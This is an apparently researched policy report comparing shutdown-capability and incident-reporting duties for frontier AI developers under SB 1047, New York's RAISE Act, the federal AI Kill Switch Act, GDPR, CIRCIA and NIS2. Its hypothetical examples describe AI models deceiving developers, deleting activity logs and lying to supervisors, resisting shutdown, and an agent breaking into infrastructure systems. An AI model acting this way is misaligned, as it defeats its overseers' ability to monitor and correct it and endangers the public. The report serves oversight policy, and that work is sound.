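# Shutdown capability and 72-hour incident reporting as legal duties for frontier AI developers

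## The two duties and how each is put together

Lawmakers have proposed two legal duties for the companies that build the most capable AI models. A shutdown duty requires a company to be able to stop a model from operating. A reporting duty requires it to tell a public authority about a serious safety incident within a fixed time, which is 72 hours in New York's law and 15 days in California's. California legislators included both duties in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The laws that California and New York have passed since then require incident reporting but not shutdown capability.

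The vocabulary varies from one law to the next. In plain words, the main terms mean the following.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A company that has trained, or begun to train, a model above a legal threshold of computing power; a "large" one also exceeds a revenue threshold |
| Model weights | The file of learned numbers that constitutes a trained model; whoever holds a copy can run it |
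| Hosted model | A model on servers that the developer or its cloud partners control, which customers reach over a network |
| Open-weight model | A model whose weights anyone may download, so that copies run outside the developer's control |
| Derivative | A model that someone makes by modifying or further training another model |
| Shutdown capability | A developer's technical and organisational ability to stop a model from operating |
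| Full shutdown | SB 1047's term for ending the training and operation of a covered model and of all derivatives the developer controls |
| Shutdown order | A government instruction to restrict or stop a model |
| Reporting window | The time the law allows between the start of the clock and the report |
| Clock trigger | The event that starts the window, such as discovery, reasonable belief or determination |
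| Staged report | A short first notice, with fuller reports as facts emerge |
| Critical safety incident | The class of event that frontier developers must report in California and New York |
| Near miss | An event that could have caused serious harm but did not |
| Loss of control | A situation in which people fail to constrain what an AI system does; each law words it differently |

### Who the duties fall on, and where their models run

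California and New York both define a frontier developer as one that uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a general-purpose model, counting later fine-tuning (further training on extra data) as well as the original run. The developer is a large one if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Both thresholds appear in California's statute, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and in the New York State Assembly (2026) bill that amended New York's RAISE Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a federal bill from July 2026, covers a system if the computing power behind it would cost more than $100 million at market prices, and a company if it earns at least $500 million a year from such a system. The bill applies to companies that operate the system and offer it to others, so it could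 cover a cloud company that serves someone else's model.

That wording matters because developers do not run all the copies of their own models. Ansari (2026) observes in *Beyond Training* that the company that trains a model is generally not the one that serves it to users. A model may run in the developer's own service, with a cloud partner, in a customer's private installation, or as a downloaded copy on anyone's machine.

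When the developer runs the model on its own service, it controls the computers and answers each request over a network, so it can refuse every request or switch the machines off. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutting down a system confined to data centres is relatively straightforward technically. Shutting down an AI agent, a model that takes actions through other software, is harder because processes it has started elsewhere may continue after the model stops.

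A developer that offers its model through a cloud partner needs the partner's help to shut it down. Amazon, for example, sells access to other companies' models through a service called Bedrock. According to *Data protection*, a page in the documentation for Amazon's cloud division, AWS, Amazon copies the model provider's software into accounts that the Bedrock team owns and runs, and the provider has no access to those accounts. It seems a developer would have to ask Amazon to remove its model from Bedrock, and how quickly that happened would depend on the contract and on how fast Amazon acted. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for handling incidents with models already in use, advises developers to take particular care where partners hold the weights and to write the right to restrict a model into their contracts.

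A private installation can put a model out of its developer's reach. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told a federal appeals court in April 2026 that it had no visibility into its models and no kill switch for them once the Pentagon had deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had a motive for putting this strongly. Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* explains that the company filed the statement to rebut the Pentagon's designation of it as a supply chain risk, because a supplier that cannot access the system cannot sabotage it. Still, the claim is what one would expect for software on a classified network that the supplier cannot reach.

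Nobody can recall a downloaded copy of a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats the release of weights as irreversible, because anyone can then modify, share and run them on their own computers. O'Brien and colleagues left open models out of their plan for this reason. So the developer's own service is the only one of the four places where the developer can count on stopping the model without anyone else's help.

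### The parts of a shutdown duty

A legal text that requires a shutdown capability has to specify what the company must be able to do, what event triggers a shutdown, who makes the decision, which copies of the model are covered, and how to verify that the capability works.

The capability usually covers several degrees of restriction. O'Brien and colleagues divide the options into blocking particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing features, prohibiting certain uses, and shutdown. Shutdown itself may mean taking the model off the market, cutting power to the machines, destroying the model, or barring its return until an independent review approves it. The AI Kill Switch Act would similarly require a company to be able to stop inference (running a model to produce output), end user access, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down.

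The milder steps exist because a full stop can itself cause harm. Customers build products on these models, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries a sudden withdrawal could lead to deaths. They point out that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many people depended on either. Withdrawing a model that hospitals or power companies had used for a year would be much harder. SB 1047 would have made developers weigh the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

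The bills differ on what triggers a shutdown. SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), left developers to set their own conditions for a full shutdown in a safety protocol and then follow it. The Kill Switch Act instead lists "covered incidents" that serve as grounds for a government order. Its capability clause would require a company to keep the switch in working order, but not to use it on its own initiative.

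In any case, someone inside the company has to be responsible for the decision. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a security team on duty around the clock, with automatic triggers for failures that could unfold faster than people can respond and human judgment for cases that need deliberation.

SB 1047's "full shutdown" covered training, but it covered the model and its derivatives only if they were "controlled by a developer". It did not cover copies that other people had downloaded. This limit keeps the duty possible to perform, but a developer could comply in full while the same weights kept running elsewhere.

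Testing gets the least attention. SB 1047 included a yearly outside audit of compliance. The Kill Switch Act provides for an audit after a company confirms that it has carried out an order. Unless the implementing rules add a drill, the first full test of a shutdown could come during an actual emergency.

### A switch and the authority to use it

A developer's ability to stop a model is separate from a government's power to order the developer to stop it. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) presents these as two measures in the Kill Switch Act. Developers would have to maintain the capability, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown. The maximum penalty would be $2 million a day for a general violation and $20 million a day for disobeying an order.

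A government might order a stop that the company has no means to carry out, or a company might have an excellent shutdown switch that no official has the authority to make it use. Having a switch also doesn't ensure that anyone will use it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an escalator at a station near Boston where riders walked past a trapped man for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button.

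Perez also looked for the gap in AI cases, using two language models to code some 1,400 incidents of AI harm under a protocol fixed in advance. The models coded roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 retained incidents as having no stop. Where a stop was possible but nobody made one, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and AI agents. These are machine judgments about what might have happened, so the pattern deserves more weight than the exact share. Still, it suggests that lawmakers who supply only the technical element, or only the legal and institutional one, will miss a good part of the problem. Of the forty AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, seven contain binding stopping requirements. None fully specifies when a stopped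 system may restart.

### The parts of a reporting duty

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists four things that the designers of a reporting system must specify: which events to report, what information to include, who must or may report, and who receives the reports. A legal duty also needs a deadline, rules on follow-up and confidentiality, and a penalty. New York's law includes all of these.

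Developers there must report four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: death or injury from tampering with or theft of the weights, death or injury from loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Most near misses therefore fall outside the duty. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses coverage of near misses as a separate criterion when rating countries' reporting systems.

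Developers send the report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The form asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model. Asking for so little is sensible when the notice is due within three days. The developer may amend the report later but does not have to. The report is exempt from public-records requests. According to the law firm Wiley Rein, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

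### How the trigger moves the deadline

The event that starts the reporting period can matter more than the length of the period, though public discussion of these laws tends to focus on the length. In an invented case, at 09:00 on Monday 3 May 2027, monitoring software at a frontier developer flags gaps in the activity log of a model doing routine work inside the company. By 15:00 on Tuesday 4 May, engineers know that the model deleted the missing entries and then gave its supervisors a false account. They also know that the entries recorded attempts to break into an electricity company's network. We assume these facts are enough for a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred. The company's lawyers want certainty, and an internal committee spends three weeks on forensic work before it records a formal determination at 15:00 on Tuesday 25 May.

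| Window | Report due if the clock starts at reasonable belief (4 May) | Report due if the clock starts at determination (25 May) |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | Friday 7 May, 15:00 | Friday 28 May, 15:00 |
| 15 days | Wednesday 19 May | Wednesday 9 June |

Extending the window from 72 hours to 15 days delays the report by 12 days, while changing the trigger from reasonable belief to determination delays it by 21. A 15-day rule that runs from reasonable belief would therefore produce a report nine days earlier than a 72-hour rule that runs from determination.

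The due date is the trigger date plus the window, so changing the trigger moves the due date by however long the company takes to get from belief to determination. If the committee had finished in five days, the choice of window would have mattered more. But legislators fix the window, while the company largely controls how long its own inquiry takes. One advantage of a determination for enforcement is that it leaves a dated record. To show when a belief became reasonable, a regulator has to reconstruct who knew what from logs and messages.

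New York uses both triggers. The New York State Assembly text requires a report within 72 hours of a determination "or" within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief, without adding "whichever comes first". The earlier trigger probably governs, since a company will nearly always have grounds for belief before it makes a determination, and the belief clause would have no effect if the company could wait for the determination. But Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* describes the 72 hours as running from determination alone. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident. The statute does not define that word, so in the invented case the report might be due on 19 May or on 9 June.

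### Why lawmakers propose them together

An incident report lets people outside the company act, including through a shutdown, but it doesn't stop anything by itself. California's legislators gave this reason for reporting in the findings of SB 53, writing that it enables the government to "monitor, assess, and respond". According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, reports also let regulators and companies coordinate on mitigation.

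In one hypothetical case in *Deployment Corrections*, attackers use a leaked model to defeat the filters on a rival company's system, and the company withdraws the system from all users. It also notifies agencies, regulators and industry partners, who then meet to discuss whether other models must be withdrawn too. Without the notice, the other developers would have gone on serving models with the same weakness.

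The power to order a stop also depends on information. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary must determine that a covered incident has occurred before issuing an order, and the developer will often be the first to know. Covered incidents include interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down, so a failed shutdown is itself reportable. Representative Nathaniel Moran, who co-sponsored the bill, also introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require reports within seven days of discovery and which he described as an early-warning mechanism, according to PYMNTS.

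The reporting deadlines do not always suit that purpose. The Kill Switch Act gives a company 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, so an official who relied on the report alone could learn of a runaway system two weeks after the company did.

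## Where the 72-hour deadline came from

Companies had worked with 72-hour deadlines for years under rules on data breaches and cyberattacks before New York put one into its AI law. In 2013, the US Department of Defense began requiring contractors to report certain cyber incidents within 72 hours of discovering them. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* lists a 72-hour duty on cleared defence contractors among the US rules still in force. The best-known 72-hour rule is Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018. It covers almost every organisation that holds personal data and probably did the most to make the deadline familiar.

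### From 24 hours to 72

The European Commission's draft regulation of January 2012 required an organisation to notify the data protection authority within 24 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, and to justify any delay. The European Parliament's 2014 version removed the 24-hour limit from the article and put a presumption of 72 hours in the explanatory recitals. In 2015, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, put a 72-hour limit in the article, but only for breaches likely to result in a high risk to people. The final text of 2016 kept the Council's 72-hour limit but applied it to a wider set of breaches.

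A 2021 US Senate bill from Mark Warner, Marco Rubio and Susan Collins would have set a 24-hour deadline for reporting intrusions. The law Congress passed in March 2022, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), set the deadline at 72 hours and barred the responsible agency from requiring reports sooner.

The 72-hour deadline looks like a compromise between authorities that wanted early notice and organisations that could not establish much in a day. The GDPR's recitals give reasons for prompt notice, but none for choosing 72 hours over 48 or 96.

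### What the four main rules require

Besides the GDPR and CIRCIA, the most relevant rules are New York's cybersecurity regulation for financial companies, in force since 2017, and NIS2, a 2022 EU directive on the security of essential services such as energy, transport and health care.

| Rule | Event | Clock trigger | Window | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to result in a risk to people's rights and freedoms | The organisation becomes aware of the breach | 72 hours where feasible; a later notice must give reasons | Nature of the breach, approximate numbers of people and records, a contact, likely consequences, measures taken or proposed |
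| New York financial regulation, section 500.17 | An incident that another authority must hear about, that is reasonably likely to do material harm to normal operations, or that puts ransomware in a material part of the company's systems | The company determines that the incident has occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours after an extortion payment | The department's electronic form, any information the department asks for, and updates |
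| CIRCIA | A substantial cyber incident at a covered critical infrastructure organisation | The organisation reasonably believes that the incident has occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment | Affected systems, dates, effect on operations, weaknesses the attacker used, the attacker's methods and identity if known, a contact |
| NIS2, Article 23 | An incident that has caused or could cause severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others | The organisation becomes aware of the incident | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a notification, one month after that for a final report | First, whether the cause may be malicious and the effects may cross borders; then a first assessment of severity; finally the full description, cause and remedies |

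Three of the four rules use a different trigger for the same 72 hours. New York's Department of Financial Services, which will also receive the AI incident reports, changed its trigger while drafting its rule. Its first proposal, in September 2016, counted the 72 hours from when a company became aware of an event. The revised version counted them from when the company determined that an event had occurred, which gave companies time to investigate first.

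CIRCIA's clock starts earlier, when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred. The company still has to investigate enough to give that belief a factual basis, according to Mondaq's *What CIRCIA Means For The Nation's Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

The European wording needed more interpretation, because Article 33 of the GDPR does not define "aware". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, defines it in *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023). An organisation is aware once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data. The guidelines update a version that the EDPB first endorsed on the day the GDPR took effect.

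This allows a company to investigate briefly after the first alarm, before the 72 hours begin. If it sees signs of an intrusion into its network, it becomes aware when a check confirms that the intruder reached personal data. If an employee loses a USB stick with unencrypted records on it, the company becomes aware when it realises the stick is gone, even though it may never learn whether anyone read the files.

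The regulators do not allow the short investigation to become a full one. The law firm Wyrick, drawing on a companion set of EDPB examples, warns clients that they probably can't gain time by arguing about when they became aware, because the notice does not have to wait for a complete risk assessment.

### Why lawmakers wanted the news quickly

The main argument in the United States was that reporting would help warn the next target. Before CIRCIA, the federal government relied largely on victims to volunteer information. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) reports that Congress made reporting mandatory after two large attacks, the compromise of the software company SolarWinds and the ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline. The reports go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is supposed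 to use them to send help to the victim, look for trends across industries, and tell other defenders what to guard against, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026).

This works only if attackers reuse their methods and the agency passes on what it learns while the warning is still useful. Attackers often do reuse their methods, since an intruder who finds a way into one water utility's control system can try it on the same equipment elsewhere. But a deadline for companies doesn't make the agency send warnings any faster.

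The GDPR's recitals put more weight on the people whose data has leaked. If these people hear in time, they can change passwords, cancel cards and watch for fraud. An organisation must tell them directly when the risk is high. If it has not, a regulator that has received notice of the leak can order it to.

Early reporting can also help to preserve evidence. Systems overwrite their logs on a schedule, attackers delete traces, and staff who rebuild an infected machine may wipe the evidence on it. An investigator who learns of the incident within three days can ask for copies. However, a separate duty to keep records preserves much of the same evidence without a short deadline. CISA's proposed rule would require organisations to keep data about reported incidents for two years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026).

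Uber learned in November 2016 that intruders had copied data on 57 million riders and drivers. It paid the intruders $100,000 and concealed the breach for a year. In 2022, a US jury convicted its former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime. US state laws already required Uber to notify people, so a firm deadline might not have changed much, since a company set on hiding a breach will ignore the deadline too. A deadline is more useful against ordinary delay, when lawyers and managers keep asking for another week to investigate. Failing to report within 72 hours is itself a violation, which the regulator can prove without showing that the delay hurt anyone.

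### What a short deadline costs

An organisation knows least about an incident in its first days. *What CIRCIA Means For The Nation's Critical Infrastructure* gives the example of a water utility whose operator notices a control system communicating with the outside world. The cause could be a badly configured device, a curious researcher or the start of an attack. The staff investigating the cause are also the people who can tell the lawyers whether the event is reportable, and someone must have the authority to decide. The article sensibly recommends settling those questions before an incident, though a small utility may have nobody to spare for it.

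Companies have an incentive to report too much when they are unsure whether an incident qualifies and can be penalised for not reporting it. James Dipple-Johnstone, then a deputy commissioner at the UK's data protection regulator, described this problem in a speech in September 2018, less than four months after the GDPR took effect. His office's breach line was receiving about 500 calls a week, and in roughly a third of them the caller decided, after talking to the office, that the breach did not meet the reporting threshold. Some organisations were reporting everything as a precaution, and others had misread the deadline as 72 working hours. A regulator that receives many trivial reports may be slower to spot a serious one.

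Having to report the same incident more than once adds to the burden. In slides for national governments, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) listed five EU laws that require incident reports and noted that one event may have to be reported to different authorities in several countries. In the United States, a listed company must also disclose an attack in a public filing within four business days of determining that it is material. Many comments on CISA's proposal asked for a narrower scope, less burden and better alignment with other federal rules, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Eyes September Date for Final Cyber Incident Reporting Rule*.

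### How staged reports help

Both laws let an organisation report an incident before it can fully explain it. Article 33 of the GDPR allows the organisation to provide information in phases when it does not have everything at once, and CIRCIA requires it to supplement its report as substantial new facts emerge.

NIS2 takes the idea furthest. Suppose a hospital group becomes aware at 10:00 on a Monday that ransomware has disabled its appointment system. By 10:00 on Tuesday it must send an early warning, which can simply report a serious and apparently malicious incident and say whether other countries could be affected. By 10:00 on Thursday it must send a first assessment of severity and impact, with any technical traces that would help others recognise the same attacker. An account of the root cause is due a month after that second notice. If the incident is still ongoing then, the hospital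 group sends a progress report instead, and the final report within a month of dealing with the incident.

The national authority also has to respond to the early warning, within 24 hours where possible, with initial feedback and, if the organisation asks, advice on containing the incident. Under the directive's recitals, governments should also make sure that reporting does not take resources away from handling the incident. So the 24-hour early warning is partly a way to ask for help, which gives the organisation a reason to send it.

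This deals fairly well with unknown facts, since nobody has to explain a cause on the first day. It does less about paperwork, because the hospital group now writes at least three documents instead of the one that a single deadline would require. The organisation must also still decide whether the event is reportable before it sends the first notice, and under NIS2 it has only a day to do so.

A standard form can save some of the work of reporting a breach. The EDPB (2026) adopted a common breach notification template with predefined answers, aimed particularly at small organisations without a data protection officer or legal staff. It invited comments until 5 August 2026.

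### What the record shows

Organisations sent European regulators an average of 443 breach notifications a day in the year to January 2026, or roughly 160,000 in total, according to the law firm DLA Piper's annual survey of regulators. That was up 22 percent from 363 a day the year before. These totals are not enough to tell whether the increase came from more breaches, better detection or more cautious lawyers.

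It also does not separate late notices from punctual ones, so it doesn't show what share were late. The security company Redscan provides a partial baseline. It obtained about 180 breach reports that British organisations made in the year before the GDPR took effect. On average, the organisations reported a breach 21 days after discovering it, and fewer than a quarter would have met a 72-hour deadline. Nine in ten reports left out important information, such as the impact of the breach. Organisations were therefore slow to report when no general deadline applied, but without a matching figure from later years, the deadline's effect can't be measured.

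Regulators have imposed modest fines for late reporting. The Dutch authority fined Booking.com €475,000 for reporting a breach 22 days late. The company learned of it on 13 January 2019 and reported it on 7 February. Twitter's Irish company notified the Irish regulator on 8 January 2019, one day after its data protection officer heard about a software bug that had made private posts public. But its American parent, which handled the data on its behalf, had recognised the problem by 3 January. The regulator decided that the Irish company should have known by then, so a company can't delay the start of the 72 hours by being slow to pass news between its own offices. In December 2020 the regulator fined the Irish company €450,000 for late notice and poor documentation.

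An incomplete report can draw a larger fine than a late one. In December 2024, the same regulator fined Meta €251 million over a 2018 breach of Facebook accounts. Of this, €8 million was for leaving required information out of the notification, €3 million was for inadequate records, and €240 million was for failing to build adequate protection into the system. For a large company, then, the financial pressure comes mostly from the duty to keep data safe rather than the duty to report breaches.

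The evidence on whether faster reports reduce harm is thin. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, compared US states before and after they adopted laws that require companies to tell consumers about breaches. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6 percent on average. This gives some support for notification in general, but the study compared having a law with not having one, and the notices went to consumers, who could act on them directly. It does not show whether a regulator told within 72 hours prevents more harm than one told within 24 or 96.

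CIRCIA can't fill the gap yet because its reporting duties have not taken effect. In its 2024 proposal, CISA estimated that the rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, which would file about 210,000 reports by 2033. It put the cost at $1.4 billion for industry and $1.2 billion for the federal government. That is about two reports for every three organisations, so most would have to prepare for a deadline they might never have to meet.

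### Where the number stands in late 2026

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing Article 33 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The proposal would extend the window from 72 to 96 hours and limit the duty to breaches likely to result in a high risk to people (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The Council had wanted the same high-risk threshold in 2015.

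Of the two changes, the higher threshold probably matters more, because it would remove a whole class of notices, while the longer window would delay the rest by at most a day. In a May 2026 draft, the Council of the EU (2026) said it wanted to reduce the burden on organisations while ensuring that regulators still received the relevant information. Organisations would still have to document breaches below the threshold, and the EDPB would publish lists of circumstances that do and do not pose a high risk.

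The regulators who receive the notices welcomed both changes in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 2/2026* (2026), which the board wrote with the European Data Protection Supervisor, the authority for the EU's own institutions. In their announcement, the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, they predict a significant cut in administrative work "without affecting the protection of individuals' personal data", but offer no measurements in support. Still, they had almost eight years of experience with the 72-hour rule, and they would probably have objected if they had seen the third day make a difference to victims. According to Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB and EDPS Back Digital Omnibus Simplification*, the fourth day gives organisations more time to gather information, assess the breach and decide whether they have to report it at all.

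The extension would not help every organisation. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* points out that a company subject to both laws could have 96 hours to report an event under the GDPR but still have to give notice of it within 24 hours under NIS2.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the position includes both the 96-hour deadline and the high-risk threshold. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026) explains that negotiations could not begin until the European Parliament adopted its own position, which it had not yet done. The deadline in Article 33 remains 72 hours until the two institutions agree and the amendment takes effect.

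The US rule is also unfinished, more than four years after Congress passed the statute. CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025, then its own targets of May and September 2026. It sent the final rule to the White House budget office for review on 1 October, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). In November, National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gave early 2027 as the expected effective date.

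The government has not published the final text, so it is unclear how far CISA has narrowed the definitions of a covered organisation and a reportable incident. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). The 72-hour deadline is unlikely to change, because Congress wrote it into the statute.

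### Which of the reasons apply to an AI model

The case for warning others applies to AI when developers share a weakness, as in the leaked-model example from O'Brien and colleagues. A warning is less useful when the fault comes from how one company trained one model. A utility warned about a vulnerable device can often install an update, but a developer warned about a rival's model may learn only to look for similar behaviour in its own.

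The argument about affected individuals mostly does not apply to AI incidents. Someone whose card number has leaked can cancel the card, but people outside an AI company have no comparable step to take when they learn that one of its models deceived its developer. A quick report therefore has to be useful to the authority or to other developers.

Evidence is in some respects easier to keep than after a data breach, because a developer can store an exact copy of the model and run it again under similar conditions, which isn't possible with a human intruder. Records of what the model was asked and what it did are harder to preserve, because companies delete them to save space or protect customers' privacy, and a model with access to its own logs might alter them. As with data breaches, a duty to retain records would probably protect them better than a short reporting deadline.

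The risk of concealment is a stronger reason to require reporting for AI incidents than it was for data breaches. Outsiders often discover a breach when stolen data turns up for sale or an attacker sends a ransom demand. If a model misbehaves while its developer is using it internally, only a few employees may know, and outsiders might never find out unless the law requires someone to report it.

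Over-reporting is less of a danger with a small group of frontier developers than with 316,000 organisations, and an authority could read every notice it received from them. But deciding whether an incident meets the reporting threshold is harder for AI. A company can often tell from its logs whether an intruder copied a customer database, while engineers might know every action a model took and still disagree about whether it was deception or a mistake.

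An AI agent can also do its damage long before 72 hours have passed. Much of the harm from a data breach comes in the weeks after the theft, when criminals use the stolen data, so a notice on the third day can still limit it. If an agent is breaking into other companies' systems, a notice that late may help only with the next incident. An authority meant to help contain the current incident would need something closer to the 24-hour early warning in NIS2.

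## California's SB 1047 joins the two duties, 2024

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024 with both duties in it. The Legislature amended the bill ten times and passed it at the end of August, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, so neither duty took effect.

The bill applied to "covered models". Until 2027, a model counted if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million worth of computing power. A fine-tuned version counted separately if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost over $10 million. Both duties were meant to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Critical harms also included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and crimes by a model acting with little human oversight,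 if the result was mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

### What a developer had to be able to stop

The California Legislature's final text required a developer to have a full shutdown capability before training a covered model, not just before releasing it. A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model and its derivatives.

Training is probably the easiest of these to stop. It runs on machines the developer owns or rents, and progress is saved at intervals, so a halt delays the model without destroying it. The clause on training covered the months when a model already has dangerous abilities but no customers.

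The model had to stop operating wherever it was "controlled by a developer", including inside the company and in service to customers. The bill did not define control, which leaves some doubt about whether the duty covered a model served by a cloud partner. The February draft had expressly covered computers "remotely provided by agreement", but the final text dropped that phrase. A model on a classified military network might have escaped the duty, because the bill did not apply where it strictly conflicted with the terms of a federal contract.

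Derivatives included exact copies, copies combined with other software, and copies modified without fine-tuning, for example by removing safeguards. So a developer could not have complied by switching off its main product and leaving a customised version running. Read literally, the definition covered fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would leave out most of them. This looks like a drafting error, since the supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* described a derivative as any copy or modified version. A court might also have treated a cheaply fine-tuned copy as a covered model itself, because its total training still exceeded the threshold.

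The bill required a developer to be able to carry out the shutdown "promptly". It gave developers 72 hours to report an incident but set no deadline for stopping a model. A developer and the Attorney General could have disagreed over whether taking a day to withdraw a model from every data centre was prompt.

When carrying out a full shutdown, the developer also had to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. For example, if an electricity company used a customised version of the model to balance its grid, the developer could shut down everything else first and give the company an hour's warning to change over. The clause seems to have allowed this, because it mentioned shutting down "particular" derivatives. But it did not specify how much delay was acceptable, or whether a developer could leave one version running indefinitely.

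Finally, the developer's written safety protocol had to describe in detail the conditions under which it would carry out a full shutdown. The law firm Pillsbury (2024) told clients that they would have to publish these conditions before training began. The developer could redact passages to protect public safety, trade secrets or confidential information. Some of the conditions might well have qualified for redaction, since an attacker could use them to avoid triggering a shutdown.

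The bill didn't require the conditions to be strict, so a developer could have promised to shut down only after a mass-casualty event. The main check was that a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could consider whether its protocol was worse than those of companies with comparably powerful models. That would have encouraged developers to match their competitors, but it wouldn't have helped much if all of them had weak conditions.

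### The second switch, at the data centre

SB 1047 put a matching duty on companies that operate computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to be able to promptly shut down any resources being used to train or operate models under the customer's control. At full capacity, the smallest such cluster would need about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

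This duty would have provided a backup if a developer refused to stop its model or had lost control of its own systems. It would have done less about a downloaded model, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so someone who only ran it might never have become a customer the duty covered.

The final bill didn't specify when an operator should use this switch, although the February draft had referred to "an emergency". An operator without the required policies faced a penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation, which is small for a company that rents out hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing power.

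### What a developer had to report within 72 hours

SB 1047 took its 72-hour reporting deadline from data-breach and cybersecurity rules. The 72 hours began when the developer learned of an "artificial intelligence safety incident", or learned facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one had occurred. Neither trigger required a formal determination, so a developer could not plausibly have delayed the report by postponing one.

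An event was reportable only if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in one of four ways. The examples here are hypothetical.

| What happened | Example |
|---|---|
| The model acted autonomously, other than at a user's request | An agent that is supposed to tidy up a company's code finds a password for a dam's control system and logs in |
| Someone stole, misused, accidentally released or gained unauthorised access to the weights, or the weights escaped | An engineer uploads the weights to a public website by mistake |
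| Technical or administrative controls failed critically | An update disables the filter that blocks help with making pathogens, and nobody notices for a weekend |
| Someone used the model without authorisation to cause or materially enable a critical harm | Attackers take over a customer's account and use the model to plan and launch an attack on a power grid |

The first test excluded many minor failures. For example, an agent that deletes a user's photos without being asked has acted autonomously but has not made a mass-casualty event more likely.

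However, an incident could be reportable even if it hurt nobody. The engineer's upload would have been reportable even if the company took the file down before anyone copied it, as long as the exposure had increased the risk. SB 1047 would therefore have covered near misses that New York's law does not. Wiener argued in 2026 that the bill would have covered that summer's break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

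The bill's final text named the Attorney General as the recipient of incident reports but did not specify their form, their contents or any follow-up. It exempted the full safety protocol and the auditor's report from public-records requests, but not incident reports. A company might have hesitated to put much detail in a document that a competitor or journalist could ask to see.

The penalties were also limited, because they applied only if a violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. In those cases, the Attorney General could seek up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. A developer that did not report a near miss might have faced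 a court order but no fine.

### How the text changed between February and August

The most important amendments concerned which copies of a model a full shutdown had to reach.

| Version | What a full shutdown had to stop |
|---|---|
| 7 February | The model and all copies and derivatives, on computers in the custody, control or possession of "a person" |
| 5 June | The model and all copies and derivatives, on computers held by the original developer or a cluster operator, except models offered under standard licences that the parties do not negotiate |
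| Committee text for 18 June | Training, the model, and derivatives "controlled by a developer" |
| Final text, August | Training, and the model and its derivatives if a developer controls them |

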